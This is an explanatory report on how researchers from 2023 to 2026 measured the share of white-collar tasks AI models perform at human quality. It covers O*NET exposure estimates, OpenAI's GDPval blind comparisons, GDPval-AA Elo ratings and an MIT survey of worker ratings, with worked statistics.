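# How much white-collar work AI does at human quality: the record from 2023 to 2026 and the outlook

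## Tasks, jobs and human quality: what is being counted, and where it stood in 2023

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, code, images and other material on request. Since 2023, professionals have accepted their work, or preferred it to a colleague's, on a growing range of white-collar tasks, which people do mainly with information and usually at a computer. The breadth of that range is hard to measure. Researchers have asked experienced workers to rate AI output, given models whole freelance projects, built simulated offices and run experiments with human staff, and results from a single year run from about 3% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each team chose to count.

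### Tasks and jobs

A task is one piece of work with a recognisable result, such as a memo or a bank reconciliation, and a job consists of many tasks. Researchers counting tasks across an economy usually start from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It profiles 923 occupations. Its *Task Statements* file holds 18,838 one-line descriptions of work, each belonging to one occupation. The file separates core tasks, which have a relevance of at least 67% and a mean importance rating of at least 3.0, from supplemental ones.

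O*NET's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* lists 14 tasks for an occupation that employed 376,200 Americans in 2024. Several are typical white-collar tasks, such as drafting affidavits, summarising records and researching statutes. But paralegals also meet clients, call on witnesses to testify, direct the delivery of subpoenas and take inventories of property for estate planning. A model that drafted every document perfectly would still not do those other tasks. So a finding that AI can do 60% of some set of tasks does not mean that it can do 60% of jobs. It may not even mean that AI can do the work that fills 60% of anyone's hours, since one task can take ten minutes a month and another can take up most afternoons.

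A job may not simply be the sum of such a list. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argues that a list of tasks misses tacit knowledge, working relationships and the order in which work flows from one task to the next. It adds that the database describes American workplaces, so researchers elsewhere have to map it onto their own country's occupations and lose some in the process. These complaints are fair, but researchers still use the list because nobody has a better one of comparable breadth, and because a task, unlike a job, is small enough to give to a model and check the result.

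### Three standards of human quality

Each study uses its own definition of "human quality". The three most common are work that someone could use without edits, work as good as an average worker's, and work at least as good as one particular professional's.

A shift rota shows how they differ. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a large survey by the MIT FutureTech group, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write and justify a rota for a 150-room hotel that expects to be 92% full from Friday to Sunday. The manager may use at most 760 staff hours, no shift may exceed ten hours, and everyone needs twelve hours' rest between shifts. Two housekeepers have called in sick for Saturday, the clean linen will be late, and there is a wedding.

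One answer gave headcounts and shift times for each department, with an assurance that the schedule met the budget and the rest rules. The hours add up to 402, well under the cap, but the total was missing from the answer. The shifts also had no names attached, so nobody could check the rest rules. The evaluator found the answer confusing and noted missing steps. A better answer named placeholder staff, showed the length of every shift and gave the correct total for its schedule, 514 hours.

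The survey's evaluators, who all had experience in the occupation concerned, scored such answers from 1 to 9 according to how a hypothetical manager would receive them. A 7 meets the first standard, meaning that the manager could pin up the rota unchanged and it would do the job, but only just. An 8 meets the second, meaning that the rota also matches what an average worker in the role would have produced. A 9 means that it is better than average. Across all the survey's tasks and models, 60% of answers scored 7 or more, but only 49.7% scored 8 or more.

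The third standard compares the AI's work with a professional's work on the same task. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience produced a deliverable for each task, meaning a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or drawing. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the human and AI versions without labels and said which was better, or that the two were equally good. In the hotel example, an experienced manager would draw up a second rota from the same brief, and another manager would compare it with the AI's.

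These three standards differ in kind, so they shouldn't be treated as levels on a single scale. The first judges the work alone. The second compares it with the evaluator's own idea of an average colleague, which nobody else can check. The third compares it with a real professional's work, which is a clear improvement, but the result then depends on how good that professional was and how much care they took. A usable rota can lose because the professional's was superb, and a rota with a serious error can win if the professional's has two.

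### From the chat model to the agent

What "the model" refers to has also changed. The typical chat model of early 2023 took in and produced only text. It could handle roughly 2,000 words of context and had no information about the past year unless the user pasted it in. It could write out figures for a budget, but somebody had to copy them into a spreadsheet. An agent of 2026 gets the folder of files and works in steps. It opens the documents, looks things up in a browser, runs code, builds the spreadsheet, and checks and corrects its work until it judges the task done. It can also click through ordinary office software if given a desktop. Developers use the term "scaffold" for the software around the model that supplies these tools, memory and instructions.

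A scaffold can change a score while the model stays the same. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in the autumn of 2025, a general instruction to check its work rigorously and to turn finished files into images so that it could examine the layout. They also improved the scaffold, in part by generating four attempts and having a model pick the best. The share of runs in which the agent visually inspected its own deliverable rose from 15% to 97%. Stray black squares, which had affected more than half of its PDFs, disappeared, and egregious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%. The instruction alone raised the rate at which experts preferred the model's work by 5 percentage points. A test that runs a model in a bare scaffold may therefore understate what the same model does in a better one.

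AI moved quickly from answering questions to carrying out tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) dates this shift to 2025 and cites OSWorld, which tests agents on tasks in real computer operating systems. Their accuracy had risen from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within 6 points of human performance, though they still failed about one attempt in three.

### The 2023 estimate

Before anyone had graded AI work across the economy, researchers estimated how much of it the models might touch. The estimate that most later work cites comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a team at OpenAI, the research organisation OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. They took 19,265 task descriptions from the Labor Department's database and asked of each whether access to a large language model (the kind of model behind ChatGPT) would at least halve the time a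 worker needs, with no loss of quality. They called a task that passed "exposed", and sorted tasks into categories:

- **E0, no exposure.** The model saves less than half the time, or makes the result worse.
- **E1, direct exposure.** A chat window alone saves at least half the time. Translating, summarising a medium-length document and writing code to a specification all belong here.
- **E2, exposure through added software.** The chat window is not enough, but somebody could build software on top of the model that would save at least half the time.

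Raters gave tasks that needed image capabilities a separate label, E3, but the team counted them as E2 in every analysis. "No loss of quality" meant that the recipient of the work would not notice or care that a model had helped.

E2 is a generous category. Raters had written instructions to apply it where such software was "easy to imagine". The worked examples include negotiating contracts, on the grounds that each party could write down its point of view and let a model resolve the dispute, although many people would first have to agree to work that way. They also include prescribing antihistamines and antibiotics, with the note that a human must still make the final decision.

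Eloundou and colleagues admit that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it partly because raters could easily understand it. They also guessed that real time savings would be smaller than estimated, so a high threshold left some margin. When they labelled tasks themselves, they found that halving the time corresponded closely to a model doing the core of the task or nearly all of it.

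Human raters and an early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, each applied the guide. The human raters were the paper's authors and contractors who had experience reviewing model outputs for OpenAI. They knew the models well but most of the occupations poorly, a weakness the paper acknowledges. On direct exposure, GPT-4 and the people gave the same answer for 80.8% of tasks. Random labelling would have produced about 75% agreement, because each side marked only about 15% of tasks as directly exposed. The correlation between the two sets of labels was 0.22. Together these figures imply that GPT-4 marked only about a third of the tasks that the people had marked as directly exposed. Agreement improved a good deal when E2 also counted (a correlation of 0.65), and again when the team averaged tasks into occupations, so the ranking of occupations is more trustworthy than the label on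 any single task.

The paper turns the labels into shares in three ways. The narrow measure counts only E1. The middle one, which the authors prefer, adds E2 at half weight because building the software takes further investment. The broad one counts both in full. If 4 of the paralegal's 14 tasks were E1 and 6 were E2, all with equal weight, the occupation would be 29% exposed on the narrow measure, 50% on the middle one and 71% on the broad one.

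| Measure | Share of all tasks, human raters | Share of all tasks, GPT-4 | Workers with half or more of their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: chat model alone | 15% | 14% | 3% |
| Middle: added software at half weight | 31% | 35% | 19% |
| Broad: added software in full | 47% | 56% | 49% |

The headline figures come from the middle row, which puts about 80% of American workers in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with at least half. Better-paid jobs tended to score higher, the reverse of what many people expected from automation. Translators, survey researchers and public relations specialists came near the top of the human ratings, while 34 occupations, including roofers' helpers, dishwashers and stonemasons, had no exposed tasks. *GPTs are GPTs*, as published in *Science* in 2024, put the share of jobs with over half their tasks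 affected at 1.8% for models with simple interfaces and at just over 46% with current and likely future software.

All of these numbers are predictions of how much work models could speed up. Raters read a one-line description of each task and judged whether a model could save time on it. No model carried out any of the 19,265 tasks for the study. Exposure also doesn't distinguish a tool that helps a worker from one that replaces the worker, and the study doesn't forecast when, or whether, employers would adopt the technology. The estimate has been very useful for deciding where to look, but a law firm can't use it to judge whether a model will draft a good affidavit.

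### How far the threshold and the rater move the answer

To choose tasks to test, Mertens and colleagues ran a similar exercise with a lower threshold. They asked GPT-4 which tasks a text-only model could speed up by at least 10%, and it selected 11,768 of 18,786, or 62.6%. The nearest equivalent in the 2023 paper is the narrow measure, at about 15%.

Most of that fourfold gap probably comes from the threshold. For a task that takes an hour, one rule requires a saving of thirty minutes and the other requires six. Under the six-minute rule, a laboratory experiment can qualify because a model speeds up the writing of the protocol, though a person still does everything at the bench. But the two exercises also differ in other ways. The later one assumed a model that could read 128,000 tokens (fragments of words) at a time, while the earlier one assumed 2,000 words. The later one's instructions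 to GPT-4 were also to allow for products likely to appear within one to two years. Nobody has rerun one guide with only the percentage changed, so the threshold's exact share of the gap is unknown.

Changing the rater can matter nearly as much. Lund and colleagues describe a 2026 replication in which Yin and colleagues gave the original guide to three newer models, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The models' estimates of average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. They differed most for supervisors and for occupations that mix thinking with physical work, where a one-line task description leaves out the most.

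Other re-ratings from 2026 suggest that E2, the added-software category, is the weakest part of the 2023 ratings. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) required models to base each label on retrieved evidence and on the conditions in which people do the work. The models put far fewer tasks in E2. Some tasks moved up to direct exposure, because agents can now browse and use digital tools without special software, but the share rated as not exposed at all grew substantially. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its models rated tasks as directly exposed at least as often as GPT-4 had, but rarely counted a speed-up that depended on software nobody had built. Without E2, the 2023 headline figure of 19% of workers falls to 3%.

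The 2023 scores have held up better as a ranking of occupations than as a measure of how much AI can do in each. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) rates all 19,265 tasks again by a stricter standard, whether a frontier model (one of the most capable available at the time) with typical tools could perform the task to a professional standard. Among occupations that consist mainly of mental work, the new scores correlate at 0.80 with those from 2023. This is reassuring about which jobs are most exposed to AI. However, both sets of scores are based on task descriptions, and if they share a misjudgment about what models do well, comparing them would not reveal it.

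Going further requires giving the task to a model and examining the output. The results need to show how many tasks models can now do to a given standard, and how reliably. A 60% success rate could mean that a model always succeeds at the same six tasks in ten and always fails at the other four, or that it succeeds at each of the ten six times out of ten. In the first case an employer could hand over the six tasks and stop checking them, but in the second somebody would still have to read everything.

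## Blind comparisons of AI and professional work: GDPval

In September 2025, OpenAI published GDPval, a blind comparison of AI and professional work, to measure what models can do across many kinds of office work rather than what people expect of them. The name comes from gross domestic product, because OpenAI chose the occupations by their weight in the US economy.

### How OpenAI built the test

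Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, including manufacturing, finance, health care and government. Within each sector, they selected the occupations with the highest total wages among those that consist mainly of digital work. An occupation qualified as digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its O*NET tasks, which a model labeled and the researchers weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. The occupations include lawyers, accountants and software developers, but also registered nurses, pharmacists, concierges and private detectives.

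Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call it a mistake to build a benchmark on shares of GDP. They expect AI revenue to concentrate in a few fields, such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and they built their own test from those. That makes sense for tracking where AI will earn money first, but a sample that includes order clerks and property managers is more useful for measuring how much white-collar work models can do.

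OpenAI then recruited people who had done these jobs for at least four years, accepting fewer than one applicant in ten. Each expert wrote tasks based on real work, attached the files a colleague would need, and produced the deliverable. Reviewers examined each task five times on average, checking among other things that it was typical of the occupation and that someone else in the occupation could complete it from the material supplied. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI released 220 of them, five per occupation, and the original paper's scores are based on those.

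The headline average for a GDPval task is 7 hours of expert work, but the paper's summary tables give means of 8.6 hours for the full set and 9.5 for the public one. The median is more informative because a few very long tasks raise the mean (the longest took 605 hours). Half of the tasks in the full set take four hours or less.

*GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a page from the independent AI-testing company Artificial Analysis, reproduces one public task in full. An audio technician for a touring band has to send each venue a stage plot, a diagram of where everyone stands and what the crew must plug in. The two lead singers use in-ear monitors, so each of their microphones needs a splitter that sends one signal to the earpieces and another to the venue's sound desk. The drummer also sings but wants a floor monitor instead, placed at about the ten o'clock position. The bassist doesn't sing but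 likes a microphone for banter, and also plays an accordion and an acoustic guitar, which each need their own connection box.

The deliverable is a one-page PDF with icons for all this equipment and numbered lists of inputs and outputs. It is easy to get wrong. For example, the front of the stage goes at the bottom of the page, so "stage right", the performers' right, is on the left of the drawing. A plot that reversed this would mislead the crew, however good it looked.

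Graders see the request, the files and the unlabelled deliverables. In the original tests, each model did every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Comparisons took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

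### The scores

The main result is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders rate the model's deliverable at least as good as the professional's. OpenAI published the first scores with the paper and updated them as it launched new models, in *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), *Introducing GPT‑5.4* and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

| Date of score | Model | Wins | Ties | Wins or ties |
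|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-4o (a model from spring 2024) | – | – | 12.5% |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 38.8% |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | – | – | 47.6% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 49.8% | 21.1% | 70.9% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 74.1% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | – | – | 83.0% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – | 67.3% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 80.3% |
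| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | – | – | 84.9% |

OpenAI did not report a win-or-tie rate for its later launches. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed ratings from GDPval-AA, a different test on the same tasks, and the tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that autumn include neither measure. The original test may have been near the limit of what it could measure. GPT-5.5 scored only 1.9 points above GPT-5.4, and the Pro versions of both models, which OpenAI sells for the most demanding work, scored slightly lower than the standard ones. Models have improved since April 2026, so the best would probably score above 84.9%, but perhaps not by much.

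Some of the rise comes from added tools and higher reasoning settings. GPT-5.2 had tools that GPT-5 lacked. The setting for reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works on a problem, was higher for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5.2. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, add that OpenAI has not stated how many judges it used in evaluations after the original paper. Since the tools come with the model, they hardly matter to someone who just wants the work done, but they do matter to anyone who reads the series as a measure of the models alone.

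### What a win-or-tie rate means

Graders preferred GPT-5.2's deliverable to the professional's in about 50% of comparisons, called a tie in 21%, and preferred the professional's in 29%. Because the model won more often than it lost, OpenAI could fairly say that it had reached expert level on this test.

Ties make the 50% line misleading, though. Suppose two equally good professionals compete and graders call a fifth of the comparisons ties. Each professional wins 40%, so each has a win-or-tie rate of 60%. With as many ties, a model with a win-or-tie rate of 50% would win 30% of comparisons and lose 50%. OpenAI also published scores without ties, where 50% does mean equality. GPT-5 scored 37.1% and GPT-5.2 scored 61.0%. This is a large improvement, but smaller than the jump in win-or-tie rate from 38.8% to 70.9% suggests, because more than half of that jump came from extra ties.

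The 85% figure is a share of comparisons, not the share of a job that AI can take over, and the comparisons cover only tasks that OpenAI selected because they suit this kind of test. Patwardhan and colleagues left out physical work and work that depends heavily on tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. The test can include a nurse's written care plan but not bedside care. The 220 public tasks correspond to 208 of 1,470 O*NET tasks, or 14%. The 1,470 are presumably all the tasks listed for the 44 occupations.

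A manager might spend 15 hours of a 40-hour week on the kind of work GDPval tests. If a model matched her on 85% of that work, it would cover just under 13 hours, or about a third of her week. She would still have to find out which pieces made up the other 15%, because she couldn't tell from the score.

OpenAI's own announcement of the test, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), similarly cautions that most jobs involve more than tasks that can be written down. Ronnie Chatterji, the company's chief economist, told Axios (*Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, 2025) that he expected AI's economic value to come from complementing workers. An AI company has an interest in that view, but the test's design supports the narrower claim that a high score doesn't show AI can replace the worker.

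### Objections and replies

The stage-plot brief is more than 400 words long and contains nearly every fact the technician needs. On a real tour, somebody would first have to collect those facts from five musicians. Experts rated 89% of the prompts as well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as real instructions. But a person has to write those instructions, and GDPval doesn't count that work. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much the detail matters by cutting the prompts to 42% of their length on average, removing hints about where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, largely because it struggled to work out the missing context. Newer models may cope better with less detailed instructions.

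GDPval also allows only one attempt, with no questions or feedback. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation and gives the example of a lawyer who revises a brief after hearing from the client. The score could be too high, because a model might handle a changing request badly, or too low, because GDPval counts a poor draft as a loss even when a user's comment would have been enough to get a good one.

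The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 48% on PowerPoint files, 46% on PDFs and 45% on spreadsheets, but only 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 had 22%. The low scores on plain text are surprising because these systems learned mainly from text, and graders may have rewarded attractive layouts. Claude, which came first overall, stood out for the look of its documents, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. Brand and Burnham share the concern about grading, noting that little is known about what OpenAI does to make graders think like a paying customer.

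The gap between plain-text tasks and other tasks can't be attributed to format alone, because plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and ask for different work. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was failure to follow instructions, not appearance. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, but clients do care whether a slide deck is badly formatted.

Another objection is that experts often disagree. To measure this, Patwardhan and colleagues counted two graders' verdicts as full agreement if they matched, half agreement if only one was a tie, and no agreement if they were opposite. Agreement averaged 71%, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. A single verdict is therefore weak evidence about a single deliverable. Over nearly two thousand comparisons, however, random disagreement mostly averages out, and what remains pulls scores towards 50%,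 so it can't raise a mediocre model's score to 85%. A preference that graders share, such as a liking for polish, could inflate a score, because adding graders wouldn't average it out.

Experts who re-rated GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human version found most of them usable. In 23% of ratings they thought the model's version was actually better, and in nearly half they found it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In about 29% they judged it unfit for use, including roughly 3% that they called catastrophic, a label that covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation of fraud. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so these figures imply that around 18% of all its deliverables were unusable, including about 2% that were catastrophic. GPT-5 may therefore have produced usable work on about four tasks in five, even though it won or tied only 39% of its comparisons.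 This is a rough estimate, since the second group of experts did not check whether the winning deliverables were usable.

Some tasks have become easier with time. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still ahead, but a model with a web browser can now look up what happened. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of tasks have this problem. Even if all of them had changed from losses to wins, they would account for only about 5 of the 46 points the score rose from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

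OpenAI has a conflict of interest with GDPval because it designed the test, runs the grading and uses the scores to promote its products. It also raised the score of an experimental version of GPT-5 by training it for GDPval, which shows that a developer can improve its results by training for this kind of task. To its credit, the first results put a competitor's model nine points ahead of OpenAI's best, and anyone can download the 220 public tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues published the method at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The scores since December 2025 come from launch announcements, which give much less detail than the paper.

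### A hundred times faster and cheaper

OpenAI announced that models could complete GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. It added that these figures cover only the model's running time and usage fees, not the human work involved in using it. The paper quantifies some of that work, and including it eliminates most of the hundredfold gain in speed and cost.

For the public tasks, an expert needs 404 minutes on average and costs $361. GPT-5 is 90 times faster, which works out at four and a half minutes. But reviewing a model's deliverable takes an expert 109 minutes, and if the work isn't good enough the expert has to do the task after all. If *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *H* the expert's own time and *w* the share of deliverables that pass, the expected time is:

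*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

For GPT-5, with a pass rate of 39%, that gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so the expert finishes 1.12 times as fast as without the model. Costs fall by a factor of 1.18 instead of 474.

| Model | Pass rate | Speed gain, model alone | Speed gain with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× |
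| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× |

With GPT-4o, the expert would have been quicker working alone. Under the formula, the expert breaks even at a pass rate of about 28%, where the time saved on good deliverables equals the time spent reviewing all of them. Under the same formula, even a model that worked instantly and never failed would make the expert only 3.7 times as fast, because the 109 minutes of review would remain.

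Later models pass more often but also take longer. In December 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as more than 11 times as fast as professionals, which means it could take up to 37 minutes per task. With that time and its 70.9% win-or-tie rate, the same formula gives a speedup of about 1.5 times. If GPT-5.5 takes no longer, its 84.9% win-or-tie rate would roughly double the expert's speed, and the manager with 15 hours of such work would save about 7 hours.

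These estimates could be wrong in either direction. They assume that an expert who rejects a draft starts over, though fixing it would often be quicker, and that reviewing never gets faster with practice. They also leave out the time managers spend checking human work. In the other direction, they omit the time it takes to write a detailed brief and the damage from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

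### GDPval-AA and Elo ratings

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so most newer figures come from GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs on OpenAI's public tasks. GDPval-AA gives every model the same scaffold, with a command line and a web browser. A judge model then compares two models' deliverables without knowing which model made which. These comparisons don't include the professionals' deliverables. Brand and Burnham reported in February 2026 that the judge was Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

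OpenAI built an automated judge as a substitute for GDPval's human experts. It agreed with them 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement among the experts themselves. The judge did worse on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own output.

Artificial Analysis turns the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Only the gap between two ratings has a meaning. On the usual scale, a model rated *d* points above another should win this share of their comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win:

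expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their comparisons, because 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56 and 1 divided by 1.56 is 0.64. A gap of 200 points gives 76%, and 400 gives 91%. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with a rating of 1866. The company fixes the scale by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600, so Claude Opus 5.5 should beat that model about 82% of the time. Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856) trailed the leader by less than the error margins of about 26 points.

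The level of the ratings is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every rating leaves the predictions unchanged. Claude Opus 4.8 was rated 1890 on Artificial Analysis's June 2026 leaderboard and 1600 in OpenAI's July figures for the test's second version. The drop doesn't mean Claude became worse, since GPT-5.5 also fell, from 1769 to 1494, and the gap between the two models changed only from 121 points to 106.

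GDPval-AA can't show whether a model has reached human parity, because its comparisons include no work by professionals. The leaderboard could look the same whether all of the models were better than the experts or none were.

OpenAI's win-or-tie rates can't reliably be used to place professionals on the GDPval-AA scale, because the two tests show very different gaps between the same models. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% against professionals and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.3%. Under the Elo formula, those rates would put the models about 300 and 125 points above the professionals, and so 175 points apart. On GDPval-AA, they were 531 points apart. Some mismatch is to be expected, since the tests use different judges and scaffolds and the win-or-tie rate counts a tie as a full win, but this one is too large to ignore. To place professionals on the scale, Artificial Analysis would have to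 include their deliverables in its comparisons.

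## Workers' ratings of AI output on thousands of occupational tasks

Unlike GDPval, the MIT FutureTech survey that supplied the hotel rota doesn't compare AI output with professionals' work, but it covers 6,648 O*NET tasks, about thirty times as many as GDPval's public set. Mertens and colleagues could cover so many tasks because their raters only had to read a page or two of text for each answer.

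### How the survey worked

The team began with the 11,768 tasks that GPT-4 had selected. An O*NET task description is too vague to carry out, so GPT-5 wrote six concrete examples of each task, in about 150 words or fewer. It then checked that each example needed only a written answer, contained all the necessary information and represented a meaningful part of the original task. GPT-5 rewrote examples that failed, up to ten times. The team dropped 232 tasks for which it couldn't produce enough valid examples.

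One O*NET task for restaurant staff is to prepare checks that itemise meal costs and sales taxes. In GPT-5's example, the till has failed and a server must write three bills by hand for a table of five. Food is taxed at 8% and alcohol at 10%, starters are half price before six o'clock, and two of the bills share a $12 plate of calamari. Each of those two bills should show $3 for the calamari, half of its discounted price of $6. One model charged the full $6 on each, overcharging each bill by $3.24 including tax. Another model got all three bills right. The task would take a person about five minutes. In a much longer example, which would take about a week, a training specialist must design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees.

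The answers came from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, ranging from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to Gemma 3 1B, a very small model from Google. All received the same instructions, including a 700-word limit. The raters were Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and they had to report at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each rater picked a familiar task and confirmed that the example was realistic and representative, or asked for another. The rater then scored answers from five different models on the 1-to-9 scale. Nobody told the raters that AI had written the answers. Between September 2025 and July 2026, the raters produced 60,845 usable ratings covering 12,078 examples.

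### How much of the work was usable

Raters found 60% of the answers usable without edits and 49.7% at least as good as an average worker's. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, examined a large set of the survey's ratings and found that the most common score was 9, for work of superior quality, at 27%. This is surprising because the models included several small and outdated ones. Either many of the examples were easy or many of the raters were generous.

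Results differed by job family, O*NET's term for a broad group of occupations. These are some of the 22:

| Job family | Answers usable without edits | Average time a person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |
| Life, physical and social science | 54.8% | 16.3 hours |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 21.3 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours |
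| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |

Mechanics' work scored highest because the survey tested only the written side of it. The overall 60% therefore slightly overstates how well the models did at office work. The seven office-based job families in the table, together with arts, design and media, average 57%. Legal work scored lowest, but its score is based on only 600 ratings.

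For a task that takes a person an hour and a half, the success rate of frontier models rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. An output counted as a success if it scored at least 7, and the frontier group included between three and ten leading models each quarter.

### Crashing waves and rising tides

The paper's title, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, refers to two ways AI might spread through people's work. In *How will AI automation hit*, an article for MIT's business school, Murray quotes Mertens's comparison with people on a beach. A crashing wave suddenly knocks a few of them over, while a rising tide raises the water around everyone.

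The difference depends on how quickly a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that models succeed at half of one-hour tasks, and some years later at half of ten-hour tasks. If success falls steeply with length, they might have managed only 5% of the ten-hour tasks at the start. People who do such work would see AI go from nearly useless to quite capable, while little changed for everyone else. If success barely depends on length, the models might have managed 43% at the start, and the same progress would add only 7 percentage points.

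To measure this, Mertens and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, a standard way of relating a probability to something else, in this case the time a person would need. It works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and a 60% chance has log-odds of about 0.41. For all models together, the fitted equation is:

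log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(*T*)

*T* is the time a person needs. The paper doesn't give the unit, but only minutes fit the averages. For the median task, which takes 2 hours 45 minutes, the equation gives a success rate of 60% if *T* is 165 minutes, which matches the survey, and 71% if *T* is 2.75 hours.

For a 15-minute task, log₁₀(15) is 1.18, so the log-odds are 1.02 − 0.27 × 1.18, or 0.70. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−0.70)) converts this to a success rate of 67%. For an eight-hour task, log₁₀(480) is 2.68, so the log-odds are 0.30 and the success rate is 57%. The second task is 32 times as long, but its success rate is only 10 points lower. This very flat curve is the main evidence for a rising tide, and it also means that length is a poor guide to which tasks a model will get right.

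The curve is a little steeper in several of the most typical white-collar fields, with slopes of −0.28 in management, −0.29 in computing and −0.34 in engineering. When the team compared tasks only with others from the same occupation, the overall slope flattened to −0.17. METR, a research group that tests AI models, found a slope of −1.08 on software tasks, about four times as steep as the survey's.

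Comparing old models with new ones also supports the idea of a tide, because newer models improved about equally on short and long tasks. In the fitted curves, models released in 2025 beat those from 2023 and 2024 by about 8 points on 15-minute tasks and 9 points on eight-hour tasks. Models with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had a slightly larger lead over smaller ones on the short tasks, at about 9 points, than on the long ones, at about 7.

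### Why "doubling every 2.7 months" is misleading

Mertens and colleagues also report that the length of task frontier models can complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This describes the same progress as the rise in success rates from 60% to just over 70% in 15 months. The doubling time is so short because success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, so a small rise in the success rate corresponds to a large increase in task length.

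For frontier models, the team added the release date to the equation:

log-odds of success = 0.44 − 0.31 × log₁₀(*T*) + 0.41 × *R*

*R* is the number of years between January 2023 and the model's release, so each year adds 0.41 to the log-odds of success. For a 90-minute task, a model released in mid-May 2024 has log-odds of 0.40, or a 60% chance of success. A model released 15 months later has log-odds of 0.91, or a 71% chance.

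Doubling the length of a task raises log₁₀(*T*) by log₁₀(2), which is 0.30. That lowers the log-odds by 0.31 × 0.30, or 0.093, and costs a model only about 2 percentage points. Models gain 0.093 in a little under a quarter of a year, at which point they do as well on tasks twice as long as they previously did on the shorter ones. In general:

doubling time = log₁₀(2) × |slope| ÷ yearly gain in log-odds

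With the frontier figures, this gives 0.30 × 0.31 ÷ 0.41, or about 0.23 years (2.7 months). The same doubling time with the flatter slope for all models, −0.27, would imply a yearly gain of about 0.36. That would still raise the success rate from 60% to 70% over the 15 months, so the choice of slope doesn't change the conclusion much.

A flatter slope shortens the doubling time even if models improve no faster. If the slope were a tenth as steep and the yearly gain stayed at 0.41, the doubling time would be about eight days. With METR's slope and the same yearly gain, it would be nine and a half months. Mertens and colleagues recognise this problem and prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself. On that measure, the share of answers that fail halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on the length of the task. Kwa, who led METR's research, writes in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that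 doubling the length of task a model can handle does not double the amount of work it automates.

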